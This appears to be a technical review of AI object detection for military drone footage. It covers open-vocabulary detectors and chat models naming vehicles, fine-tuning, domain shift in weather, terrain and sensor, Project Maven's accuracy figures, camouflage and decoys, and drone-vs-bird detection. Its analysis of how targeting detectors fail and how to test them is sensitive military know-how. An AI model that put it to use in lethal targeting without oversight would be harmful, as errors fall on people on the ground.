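Tsourveloudis tested five open-vocabulary detectors on the broader task of finding 80 kinds of object in 3,592 overhead images. The images come from four public collections and range from low drone shots to satellite pictures. None of the detectors had extra training on such images. He tested Grounding DINO with several kinds of prompt, some of which listed the classes present in each image.

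| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 31.3% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| LLMDet | 44.1% | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| Grounding DINO, classes present, one at a time | 60.4% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Grounding DINO, classes present, together | 69.7% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Grounding DINO, classes present, with synonyms | 62.8% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Grounding DINO, "Aerial view of" before each name | 92.6% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
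| YOLOE | 36.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| YOLO-World | 42.1% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Grounding DINO, all 80 classes | 11.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

OWLv2 did best by a wide margin but still missed three quarters of the objects. The two models fast enough for live video, YOLOE and YOLO-World, found at most 2% of the objects. The table doesn't show whether the four models other than Grounding DINO received all 80 names or only the names of objects present, so they are hard to compare with any particular Grounding DINO row.

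These figures also can't be compared with scores that use the standard IoU rule. Tsourveloudis counted a hit when a predicted box covered at least 70% of the labelled object, a measure he calls intersection over area. This is slightly stricter than the usual rule when the two boxes are the same size, since 70% coverage then gives an IoU of 0.54, but much more lenient when the predicted box is too large. A box twice as wide and twice as tall as the vehicle inside it passes, although its IoU is only 0.25. So harsh scoring of loose boxes doesn't explain the low recall.

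In the paper's tests, Grounding DINO found more objects when the prompt contained fewer names. With all 80 names, it found 218 of 86,558 objects. Given only the names of the classes present in each image, 3.2 on average, it found 2,650, and given those names one at a time, it found 3,409. Tsourveloudis concludes that the main fault is "semantic confusion". He thinks the model extracts useful features from aerial images but can't choose among overlapping names such as "vehicle", "small car" and "passenger car". He recommends that future systems select a short list of names to suit the scene.

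Shortening the list of names did improve the results, which should worry anyone who plans to give a detector a long list of military vehicle types. The abstract credits the whole fifteenfold rise in F1 to the shorter list, but the shorter list alone gave a twelvefold rise, and entering the names separately gave the rest. The improvement doesn't establish that confusion between names is the main fault, because the model still missed 96% of the objects when the prompt contained only the correct name. Removing the other names recovered fewer than 4% of the objects it had missed before. Part of the gain in F1 also comes from precision, which rises almost automatically when the prompt doesn't include objects that are absent from the image.

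The usual version of COCO, a test on everyday photographs, also has 80 classes. The paper reports that Grounding DINO reached an mAP of 52.5 on COCO without having been trained on it. The model can therefore handle a list of 80 names when the names are distinct and the photographs are taken from ground level. The aerial collections have less distinct names and are photographed from above, but the experiment changed only the names.

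The test's settings may explain some of the missing objects. The software discarded Grounding DINO's boxes with a confidence below 0.35, and unfamiliar objects tend to get low confidences. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) found that YOLO-World could draw correct boxes around unfamiliar vehicles while giving them confidences of a few hundredths or thousandths. The software also deleted one of any two boxes of the same class that overlapped by more than 10%, which can remove correct boxes in a crowded car park. A clearer experiment would lower the threshold, prompt for a general word such as "vehicle", and count how many labelled vehicles have a box of any kind on them. If most do, the model is locating vehicles but naming them wrongly or giving them low confidence; otherwise, rewording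 the prompt won't help.

Results also varied greatly between the four collections. LLMDet, which builds on Grounding DINO, reached an F1 of 53% on the first collection, DIOR, which has fairly simple scenes. Its score had fallen to 12% by the time the test reached FAIR1M, which has crowded images and finely divided classes. The 12% appears to be a running score that still includes the easier images, so the score on FAIR1M alone was probably lower. A supplier who tested only on DIOR could report a respectable score for a model that would fail on harder images.

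Detection would be easier for a military user in some ways and harder in others. Many of the study's images were taken from directly overhead, while a drone's slanted view often shows the sides of vehicles, as do the photographs these models learned from. The study's list also contains classes, such as "unworking chimney", that few units would search for. But an analyst can't tell the model in advance which classes are present, and the low recall came from daylight stills that hadn't been compressed for a radio link. The study is good evidence that a unit needs to test an open-vocabulary detector on its own footage with its own list of names, but it only weakly indicates what the score would be.

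### Chat models: naming compared with finding

Chat models can often name an object someone points out, but they are much worse at finding it themselves. Zhan and Yuan (2026), in *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M*, tested eleven chat models on 261,000 images from public low-altitude collections. Some of the models dated from 2023, and the newest, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025. For one collection, DroneVehicle, the benchmark includes three tasks: naming the object in a given box, counting objects of a given class, and drawing boxes around them. These are the results for four models released for anyone to run.

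| Model | Names the boxed object | Gives the right count | Finds objects (AP at IoU 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 77% | 22% | 0.04% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 72% | 27% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70% | 28% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 65% | 29% | 2.0% |

Of the four models, LLaVA-1.5 scored highest at naming objects but close to zero at finding them. On VisDrone, where objects are smaller and more crowded, Qwen2.5-VL was the best of the four at finding objects but reached only 1.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than these models at naming and counting. On DroneVehicle, it correctly named 90% of the boxed vehicles and gave the right count 30% of the time. On VisDrone, its count was right for 25% of questions.

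The naming scores are less impressive than they look because the benchmark accepted "vehicle" as a correct answer for a car, bus, truck or van. Every class in DroneVehicle is a type of road vehicle, so a program that always answered "vehicle" would score about 100%. Scores were much lower when the test required finer distinctions. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named 28% of the boxes from WebUAV-3M, which has more than 200 classes.

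In the counting and finding tasks, Zhan and Yuan asked only about classes that the labellers had marked in the image, which made the tasks easier because the models never had to report that an image contained no buses, for example. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a model invents vehicles in an empty scene, which an analyst would need to know. The counting score seems to require the exact number, so an answer of 29 for 30 cars would score no better than an answer of 3. The average precision in the last column may also depend on the order in which each model listed its boxes, but none of these issues explains the values near zero.

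Since chat models are weak at finding objects, a detector could draw the boxes and a chat model could name what is in them. Ranasinghe and colleagues, two of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, tried this. They prompted YOLO-World with the single word "vehicle", cut out whatever it boxed, and asked a chat model to label each cut-out. Their most relevant data are 2,595 images of eight classes of military vehicle at distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres. In one version of the test, the chat model described the vehicle step by step and then chose a label from a list.

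| Model | 1,000 m | 2,000 m | 3,000–5,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 73.5% | 36.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% | 66.1% | 30.7% |
| CLIP | 18.4% | 14.2% | 1.4% |

All four models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current products perform, though accuracy may still drop with distance in newer models. In this test, accuracy held up fairly well to 2,000 metres and then fell by half, so an average over all distances would have hidden a range at which the system was wrong two times in three. Even at long range, the three chat models scored well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight labels, but CLIP, an early model that matches images to text, did worse than chance.

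When the chat models had no list to choose from, they often used words that didn't match the official class names, so the researchers took the word that came up most often for each true class. If they then counted that word as correct, as the description suggests, a model that consistently called an armoured personnel carrier a tank would have received credit for it. The results with a fixed list are more trustworthy.

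The percentages cover only the naming stage. Ranasinghe and colleagues give no recall for YOLO-World, so a vehicle it failed to box would not lower any of the scores above. They also propose using the chat model to reject false alarms, and show an example of it doing so. This could be valuable because it would let the detector run at a very low confidence threshold. But they don't report how many false alarms the chat model rejected or how many real vehicles it wrongly rejected, and both counts are needed to judge whether the idea works.

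A test that included 2026 models used a much easier view. The AI-testing company Andon Labs built Drone-Bench, in which a model has to make a small drone find and follow a particular person inside an office. Anthropic, which makes some of the models, published the results. Andon Labs tested 15 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on five subtasks and compared them with software its staff had written with the help of AI. Newer models generally did better, and Fable 5 did best. It matched or beat the staff's software in at least one of ten runs on four subtasks, including detection, but its average run did so on only three.

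This is a sign of rapid progress, but in programming. The model writes or adapts the software that detects a person, starting from a photograph of the person's face, so the score doesn't show how well the model itself would spot a vehicle in a frame. Anthropic notes that the tests all took place in one office, with slow drones and few people. A person across a room also fills far more of the picture than one seen from 500 metres up. A buyer can fairly infer that the 2024 and 2025 scores above are out of date, but can't tell from these tests how much current models have improved at detecting small objects from the air.

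### What fine-tuning buys and what it costs

The largest improvements in these studies came from fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Grounding DINO, already trained on everyday images, in several ways on two public collections of drone images, VisDrone and UAVDT. Their own method, DroneFINE, adds small trainable parts to the image-processing stage and leaves that stage's original parts unchanged. The table shows mAP50 on test images from the same two collections.

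| Training on drone images | VisDrone | UAVDT |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 26.9% | 18.5% |
| Box-drawing stages only | 59.6% | 40.9% |
| Image-processing stage as well | 61.3% | 38.6% |
| DroneFINE | 61.2% | 43.6% |

Training only the stages that draw the boxes more than doubled the score on both VisDrone and UAVDT. Also training the whole image-processing stage added less than two points on VisDrone and lost two on UAVDT. UAVDT's video frames closely resemble one another, and the researchers explain that the model learned those particular scenes too closely when more of it was trained. A supplier who fine-tunes on a few hours of a customer's video runs the same risk. DroneFINE avoided the loss. It adds only 1.5 million trainable values to the image-processing stage, whereas training that whole stage adjusts 27.5 million.

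These gains were measured on new images from the same collection as the training images, with the same classes and similar cameras and scenes. Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method*. They trained YOLO-World on about 245,000 images from other drone collections, excluding VisDrone's images, and then tested it on VisDrone. The largest version's mAP50 rose from 13.9% to 19.4%, and the smallest version's rose from 7.9% to 16.0%. On a collection of satellite images, the largest version gained less than two points.

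Their headline gain is 5.3 points on the stricter mAP50:95 metric. The new training images account for 3.6 points, and a redesigned part of the model for the other 1.7. A military buyer may gain less than 3.6 points from the new images, because several of the training collections show road traffic much like VisDrone's.

The studies suggest that the benefit of training on drone images shrinks quickly as the test images differ more from the training images. Fine-tuning on VisDrone added 33 points or more when Wu and colleagues tested on VisDrone, but between 3 and 10 points when Liezenga and colleagues tested on military footage from the air. Training on other drone collections added 5 to 8 points on VisDrone for the three sizes of YOLO-World. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different models. Still, a buyer who hears that a detector scores 60% on VisDrone has little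 reason to expect a score near 60% from a new drone over a new country.

Fine-tuning can make a model worse on images unlike its training data. In the military test, fine-tuning on drone images made every model worse on ground footage and on objects that appear large in the frame. These losses overlap, since ground footage contains more large objects. The loss on large objects matters even to a unit that only flies drones, because when an operator zooms in on a suspicious truck, the truck becomes a large object and the fine-tuned model may do worse than the original.

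Wu and colleagues measured the same loss on everyday photographs. After fine-tuning on drone images with DroneFINE, their model scored an mAP of 44.9 on COCO, against 42.5 with full training of the image-processing stage, so DroneFINE kept more of the model's general ability. How much the model lost is unclear, because the paper gives no COCO score from before fine-tuning. Tsourveloudis quotes a score of 52.5, but it is for a larger version of Grounding DINO, so using it as the starting point would exaggerate the loss.

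After fine-tuning, the general-purpose DroneFINE models are about as accurate on VisDrone as RemDet-X, a purpose-built drone detector. The smallest DroneFINE model scored 38.4 on mAP50:95 and the largest scored 42.3, compared with 40.0 for RemDet-X. DroneFINE runs at under three frames a second on the researchers' older graphics card. The main reason to choose it is the text prompt, which lets a user search for something that was not in the fine-tuning data.

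But fine-tuning may weaken that ability too, and a high score on VisDrone's ten classes wouldn't rule this out. Testing on COCO is only a partial check, because it consists of common objects photographed mostly from the ground. The buyer can check by choosing a few kinds of object that the supplier did not use in training, such as fuel trucks or excavators, and labelling them in the unit's own drone footage. The tester then runs the same prompts on the original and fine-tuned models. If the fine-tuned model finds fewer of these objects, fine-tuning has made it more like a closed-set detector, though it is still slower than one.

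## Testing under changed weather, place, sensor and viewing angle

A detector that finds 90% of vehicles over a desert in July may find 30% over snow in January with the same software. Engineers call the cause domain shift, a difference between the footage used to train or test a model and the footage it processes in use. A model tends to make more mistakes when its training footage differs from the footage in use. If only the test footage differs, the model may work as well as before, but its score misleads the buyer. A tester can measure the effect before a purchase, but only by splitting the footage by place, date and camera.

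### How footage can change

Let x stand for a frame and y for its contents, meaning the objects in it, their positions and their correct labels. P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that frame with those contents. Domain shift between a test and actual use means that

P_test(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

This probability is the product of P(y), how often such contents occur, and P(x | y), how they look on camera.

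When P(x | y) changes, the same objects look different. Snow hides the edges of a parked truck, and an infrared camera shows its warm bonnet as a bright patch. The correct label is still "truck", but the model's training images may not include any trucks that look like this.

A change in P(y) means a different mix of objects. Suppose a detector finds 90% of trucks and 50% of people. On test footage where 80% of the objects are trucks and the rest are people, its recall is 82%. Over a village where only 20% are trucks, its recall falls to 58%, although it still detects each class at the same rate. The mix also affects how a model should label unclear objects. If a blurred shape could equally well be a car or a truck, "car" is the better guess in city traffic and "truck" in a supply convoy.

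The correct answer for the same picture can also change because the label's meaning changes. Someone counting hulls would include a tank with its turret blown off, but someone counting working tanks would not. In DroneVehicle, a public collection of paired daylight and infrared drone images, "freight car" means the largest kind of lorry, but an American user who types it into an open-vocabulary detector probably wants a railway wagon.

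The fix depends on what has changed. If the images look different, the detector usually needs new training images. If the mix of object classes has changed, a tester can often recalculate the score from the results for each class and choose a new threshold. If the meaning of a label has changed, somebody has to relabel the footage, because more images with the old labels would only reinforce the mistake.

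### Weather, terrain, cameras and vehicles

Most public test images show clear weather. *HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found this in the main drone collections, including VisDrone and UAVDT, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports the same problem for systems that look for drones from the ground. A high score on VisDrone therefore gives a buyer very little evidence of how well a detector works in fog.

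To fill the gap, Feng and colleagues added artificial haze to clear drone images, using a standard formula for how haze changes the brightness of each pixel:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Haze reduces the contrast between a vehicle and the road exponentially with distance, and denser haze reduces it faster. At a density of 0.02 per metre, the light end of the range the researchers used, 37% of the contrast is left at 50 metres, 14% at 100 metres and less than 2% at 200 metres. A supplier's haze test from 50 metres up is therefore almost worthless as evidence for a flight at 200 metres through the same air. In a slanted view, the far side of the frame also loses much more contrast than the near side.

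The researchers then used hazy images to test Faster R-CNN, a closed-set detector trained only on clear drone images. It scored an mAP of 39.5 in artificial haze and 21.5 on 200 drone photographs taken in real fog. After training that included hazy images, its scores rose to 48.7 and 33.4. The paper's main tables don't give the detector's score on the clear originals, so they don't show how much the haze lowered its performance. The real photographs may also differ from the artificially hazy ones in place, height and angle, so fog alone may not explain the lower scores on them.

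The best evidence on terrain comes from Project Maven. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the programme in 2026, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines. The background there was mostly green and the objects were different. She didn't define accuracy or say how much each change contributed to the drop.

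Height, angle and distance also affect accuracy. Training on drone images made detectors worse on the military footage shot from the ground. Chat models' accuracy at naming military vehicles fell by about half beyond 2,000 metres. A tester can shrink a low-altitude recording to imitate the smaller objects seen from higher up, but this doesn't reproduce the haze or the change in perspective.

An object such as a vehicle can appear to belong to one class in a daylight image and another in infrared, as *Large Language Model Guided Progressive Feature Alignment for Multimodal UAV Object Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The images may also be misaligned because the cameras differ and don't always record at the same instant, which can spoil a test that reuses daylight labels on infrared frames. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a 4.5-metre car travelling at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres.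 If it drives parallel to the frame's edge, even a perfect infrared detection would have an IoU of only 0.24 with the daylight label, and the software would count it as both a miss and a false alarm. Labellers should therefore check each set of images separately.

Compression is the easiest change to isolate. The tester compresses a clean recording to the bit rate of the drone's radio link, runs the detector on both versions and scores both sets of detections against the same labels. Any difference in score is due to compression. The test leaves out dropped frames and interference unless the tester adds them.

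New and damaged vehicles are harder to plan for because nobody can collect images of a vehicle before it appears. In Ukraine, for example, Maven's algorithms failed to recognise tanks and couldn't distinguish intact ones from those that had lost their turrets.

### Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

The best-known figures on domain shift in a military system come from Maven's tests with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Bloomberg reported in 2024. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow, according to York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Air Force Times, citing the same report, puts Maven's rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

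These numbers, which people often quote in discussions of drone video, probably come mainly from tests on other imagery. York writes of "various types of imaging data". *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists satellite photographs, satellite video, radar and infrared among Maven's inputs. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, the corps began testing the Maven Smart System in 2020, the year the programme also started training models on satellite photographs. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that soldiers and marines used commercial satellite imagery in the corps' first Scarlet Dragon exercise, late that year. Satellites are therefore the likeliest source of most of the test images, but none of these accounts confirms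 this.

The difference between satellite photographs and drone video matters to a buyer of drone software. In a satellite photograph at 30 centimetres per pixel, a tank with a 7-metre hull is about 23 pixels long, and the analyst has one still view from above. A drone can zoom in, circle the tank and film it moving. Its detector might therefore do better than 60%, or it might do worse because of blur and compression.

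The accounts also leave out the number of tanks, the number of false alarms, whether Maven had to find the tanks or only name them, and how well soldiers did in snow. If the soldiers' rate also fell, say from 84% to 50%, snow would have made the pictures hard for soldiers as well as Maven. If it stayed at 84%, the problem was probably Maven's training data, which according to DeepLearning.AI consisted largely of desert images.

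Manson later told The Wire China that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30% and the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow. (The 30% that Bloomberg reported may come from the same period.) The Americans collected new satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the companies that had supplied the algorithms retrained them. Manson told The Wire China that recovery "took time", but in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast with an automatically generated transcript, she speaks of retraining overnight. Both accounts can be true, because a round of training may take one night and a usable model may need many rounds.

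By May 2022 the corps was often passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians with Maven's help. Kraus reports 70 on some days and a record of 267. The corps evidently found the software worth using, but Kraus doesn't report how many of the points were correct or how many vehicles the system missed. Manson says scores "started to come back up" but doesn't give the level they reached.

No newer figures seem to have replaced the old ones, and Air Force Times was still using them in 2026. Manson reports on a later effort, begun in 2023, to recognise Chinese ships. The team collected an enormous amount of imagery and showed the top US general an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but she told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". On boats with a single camera, even a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking. She also told Bateman that target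 recognition on board the autonomous drones she had studied had not succeeded, partly because it was hard to fit the software to many kinds of drone.

### The Air Force program that was sure of itself

A US Air Force experiment shows why testers should check whether a program's confidence matches its accuracy in each new condition. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the experiment to a Defense One reporter in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first received data from a sensor looking at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. The program was right about 25% of the time on this second set, although Simpson said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of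 the time."

The 90% was the program's confidence in the new conditions, though people sometimes retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The article says only that the program had performed well in the original conditions. Simpson may have meant that its average confidence was 90%, or that it reported high confidence in nine cases out of ten. Either way, an analyst who relied on the displayed confidence would have had no warning of the errors. Raising the confidence threshold, the usual way to remove doubtful detections, would have removed few of the wrong ones.

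The viewing angle alone may not have caused the failure, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. To separate the causes, a tester would change these three factors one at a time, returning to the original set-up before each change. A final run should combine all three changes, because they can do more harm together than separately.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot cited in the article, similarly attributes such brittleness to training with too many images from one vantage point or sensor. Armed forces can't easily correct this because Russian and Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than the pedestrians and streetlights a self-driving car has to recognise. Programs still need testing when training images are scarce. A few dozen labelled images from the new sensor would have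 exposed an error rate of 75% before anyone relied on the program.

### Holding out whole sites, dates and sensors

The usual random split of video frames hides the effect of domain shift, because almost every test frame has a nearly identical frame in the training set. Suppose a supplier has five flights with 1,000 labelled vehicles. In a random split, the tester shuffles all the frames into five groups, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating until each group has been tested once. To hold out whole flights, the tester follows the same steps but uses the five flights as the groups. Both methods count each vehicle once.

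| Flight | Vehicles | Found, random split | Found, whole flight held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, summer | 400 | 368 (92%) | 340 (85%) |
| Farmland, summer | 300 | 273 (91%) | 231 (77%) |
| Town, autumn | 200 | 178 (89%) | 130 (65%) |
| Farmland, snow | 50 | 45 (90%) | 14 (28%) |
| Town, night, infrared | 50 | 46 (92%) | 10 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 910 (91%) | 725 (73%) |

With the random split, the model appears to work equally well everywhere. Holding out whole flights lowers overall recall to 73%, which is still inflated because the easy desert flight supplies 40% of the vehicles. If each flight counts equally, average recall is 55%. The supplier could quote 91%, 73% or 55% for the same product, but a unit that flies at night over towns could expect recall nearer 20%.

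A buyer should ask for the result in each condition, the number of objects it is based on, and the worst result alongside the average. A rate measured as 10 vehicles out of 50 is a rough estimate at best. Even if the 50 vehicles were independent of one another, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, and vehicles from one flight are not independent. Chance also makes the lowest of many results look too low. If a detector's true rate is 80% in each of ten conditions, and the tester checks 50 vehicles in each, the lowest result will typically be about 71%. The tester should therefore test the weakest condition again on new footage before drawing conclusions from it.

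How the unit will use the product determines which data the tester has to hold out of training. For a move to a new country, that means every flight from some sites. For year-round use, it means whole seasons, and for a new camera, it means testing on a camera that the developers never used. It also helps to hold out individual vehicles. Test ranges often reuse the same few trucks, and a model that has learned their dents and paint will do well at any site where those trucks appear, even one held out of training.

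Paired images make it easier to tell what caused a drop in a detector's score. *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022) describes a collection of aerial and ground images showing the same scenes with and without haze, with haze measurements taken on site. Testers can use these to plot a detector's score against haze density, which is far more informative than a single score for "bad weather". The collection is small, at 359 images by Feng and colleagues' count, and they object that the haze is artificial smoke.

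Testing has to continue once a unit has the system, because the weather and the enemy's vehicles will keep changing. Average confidence is a poor way to detect failure, as the Air Force program's reported confidence stayed high while it failed. A person can instead check a random sample of detections. If a system's reported confidence of 90% is accurate, 14 or fewer of 20 sampled detections will be correct only about 1% of the time. A system that is right 25% of the time would get about five right, so even this small check would almost certainly have caught the Air Force failure. Finding missed objects still requires the separate review of video in which the system reported nothing.

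### Camouflage, decoys and printed patterns

Camouflage changes how a vehicle looks, and decoys add objects that resemble vehicles. Both are forms of domain shift that an enemy creates on purpose. Accidental shift varies with the weather, but an enemy who learns which conditions make a detector fail can create them every day. The detector's performance in its worst condition is therefore a better guide than its average performance against an enemy who adapts.

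There are strong opinions about how much camouflage matters but few good measurements. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He thinks the technology suits large offensives, in which vehicles are in the open. He has direct experience, and his company makes semi-autonomous drones, so he has little commercial reason to understate what automation can do. But his figure is an estimate, without a count of targets or a comparison with the same vehicles uncovered.

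The target in the Scarlet Dragon exercise of 2020 was an inflatable tank standing in the open, and according to Army Times the teams used satellite imagery and an algorithm to identify it. The exercise succeeded as a rehearsal of the steps from image to strike, but it would have failed as a test of resistance to decoys, because the algorithm picked out an inflatable. A detector's precision in such a test depends on whether the labellers count inflatables as tanks. Suppose a range has ten real tanks and ten inflatable ones, and a detector marks eight of each. Precision is 100% if every inflatable counts as a tank and 50% if only the real ones count. Recall is 80% in both cases, so a supplier who quotes only recall can avoid saying how decoys were labelled.

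A fair test films the same vehicles covered and uncovered, from the same heights and on the same day, and includes decoys with their own label. The tester reports recall separately for covered and uncovered vehicles, along with the share of decoys that the system marked as real. Human analysts should also judge the same footage, since a net that hides a truck from software may also hide it from people.

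Printed patterns meant to confuse a detector need the same physical comparison. A pattern pasted into a digital image never passes through haze, a lens or a radio link, so the result may not hold for a real vehicle seen from a drone. It also may not hold for another detection model. A supplier who claims resistance to such patterns should state which patterns the testers used, whether those patterns were designed to confuse that specific detector, and how far recall fell.

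### What the remedies achieve

Using local images is the remedy with the best evidence. The next table gives Feng and colleagues' results for Faster R-CNN and VFNet, another closed-set detector. The real-haze column matters most to a user.

| Detector and preparation | mAP, artificial haze | mAP, real haze |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, clear images only | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| Same detector, best haze-removal software | 44.8 | 24.2 |
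| Faster R-CNN, artificial then real haze | 48.7 | 33.4 |
| VFNet, artificial haze only | 49.5 | 25.6 |
| VFNet, artificial then real haze | 49.5 | 35.6 |

Training VFNet further on 400 photographs of real fog raised its score in real fog by 10 points. There were 20 times as many artificial images, so a unit may gain a lot from a modest amount of labelled local footage. But the 200 test photographs were collected as part of the same effort as the 400 training photographs, so the improvement could be smaller in fog in another country.

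Synthetic images are a weaker substitute. VFNet's score was almost 24 points lower in real haze than in the artificial haze it had trained on, and all 20 detectors in the paper's main comparison did worse in real haze, by 4 to 19 points. Synthetic images are still useful for the first stage of training, and they may be the only choice for missiles or vehicles that nobody can photograph. But a supplier should never use them as the only test, because artificial haze can look convincing to people and still leave out whatever causes a detector to fail.

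Removing haze from the images before detection helped little. Feng and colleagues tried nine haze-removal programs. The best raised the detection score by 2.7 points in real haze, and three lowered it. The program rated best for image quality added less than one point, so a clear picture in a sales demonstration is not evidence of better detection.

Another approach uses unlabelled local images, which a unit could collect in a day. In *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), one copy of a detector marks vehicles in hazy images, and a second copy learns from the marks that pass a confidence threshold. On artificial haze, this raised mAP50 from 34.6% to 66.9%, and average precision for trucks from 13.6% to 44.9%. The paper also claims that the method beats training on labelled hazy images, but this is less certain. Its scores for three of the rival detectors match those of Feng and colleagues to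 the decimal, but Feng and colleagues report them simply as mAP. If they used the stricter mAP50:95, the comparison mixes two measures. The method also depends on the first copy being right when it is confident, and the Air Force program was confident but wrong.

Maven's algorithm improved quickly with frequent retraining. In its 2017 trial, accuracy rose from about 60% a few days in to about 80% just over a week in, after a handful of software updates, according to UAS Vision. However, the ScanEagle drone kept filming one region, so the later footage may have resembled the footage behind the updates. The early system did worse elsewhere. Kraus describes special operators in Somalia who found it useless and disconnected it. It later helped them somewhat, including in a raid where it detected a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were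 still wrong.

Retraining also requires good labels, quickly. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. An army that needs its detector in the first days of a war has to collect and label images of the likely terrain and vehicles beforehand. Each new version has to be tested again in the old conditions, since a model adapted to snow may get worse over sand. The VFNet results don't show whether this happened, because the identical scores in artificial haze suggest that the researchers measured them before the final stage of training.

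The US Army is trying to combine varied training images with rapid updates in its aided target recognition tool, which it refines with soldiers' feedback. According to ExecutiveGov, the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, is pairing the tool with software that lets several drones work together, and then plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The announcement contains no detection or false-alarm rates. Yuma is desert, where Maven's early models also did best. Even after an excellent result there, the Army would need to repeat the test over forest, farmland and snow, with the same software version and confidence threshold.

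## Detecting other drones in flight

A small drone is harder to detect than a vehicle, whether the camera is on the ground or on another drone. At a few hundred metres a quadcopter may be only a few pixels wide, and a bird at a different distance can look much the same. The background behind the drone can also change from clear sky to a wooded hillside within seconds. The main public tests include birds, clutter and moving cameras, but their usual scores don't measure how far away a system detects a drone or how many false alarms it raises per hour, which are the two things a guard most needs to know.

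### A few pixels, moving fast

The table shows the earlier pixel calculation for a quadcopter 0.4 metres wide. The daylight camera records frames 3,840 pixels wide. The thermal camera records frames 640 pixels wide, the most common width in public thermal drone datasets.

| Range | Daylight, 60° view | Daylight, 10° view | Thermal, 10° view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 13 px | 88 px | 15 px |
| 200 m | 6.7 px | 44 px | 7.3 px |
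| 500 m | 2.7 px | 18 px | 2.9 px |
| 1,000 m | 1.3 px | 8.8 px | 1.5 px |

With the 10-degree lens, the daylight camera still records something at a kilometre. But covering the whole horizon would take 36 such views, so another sensor usually has to direct the camera.

Speed makes tracking harder. At 30 frames a second, a drone crossing the view at 20 metres a second moves 67 centimetres between frames, which is more than its width. Its boxes in consecutive frames don't overlap at any range or zoom, so a tracker that links boxes by overlap will lose it unless it also predicts movement. If the camera is on a drone too, the background also moves. Through the 10-degree daylight lens, turning the camera a tenth of a degree shifts the whole picture by 38 pixels.

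A single camera also can't easily measure distance. A gull with a 1.4-metre wingspan at 350 metres is as wide in the picture as the quadcopter at 100 metres, so a detector can't tell them apart by size.

### The Drone-vs-Bird challenge

Researchers have run the Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge since 2017. Entrants must draw a box around every drone in a set of videos and ignore birds and other distractions. *Drone vs. Bird Detection* (Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues, 2021) gives detailed results for the 2020 edition, which had 77 training videos and 14 test videos of up to about a minute each. Three teams submitted valid results. The last column is calculated from recall and the 14,626 labelled drone boxes.

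| Team | AP | Boxes submitted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradiant | 80.0% | 57,430 | 87.2% | 22% |
| Alexis | 79.8% | 118,934 | 87.4% | 11% |
| Eagledrone | 66.8% | 15,102 | 72.9% | 71% |

The team with the lowest average precision (AP) had by far the highest share of correct boxes. The other two submitted huge numbers of low-confidence boxes, which AP hardly penalises. On one video with 733 labelled boxes, the Alexis team submitted 57,005 and missed 60% of the labelled ones. Coluccia and colleagues point out that a user could filter out many of the low-confidence boxes, but the ranking still doesn't show which system would give a guard the fewest false alarms.

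Gradiant's AP was 99.9% on a video of a large, clearly visible drone and 38.9% on one filmed at twilight. On two of the three videos from moving cameras, it was 42.3% and 54.8%. False alarms generally rose for all three teams when several birds appeared. The organisers had not labelled the birds in the training videos, so the models could not learn "bird" as a class from them. Every test video contained a drone, so the challenge didn't test how systems respond when only birds are present.

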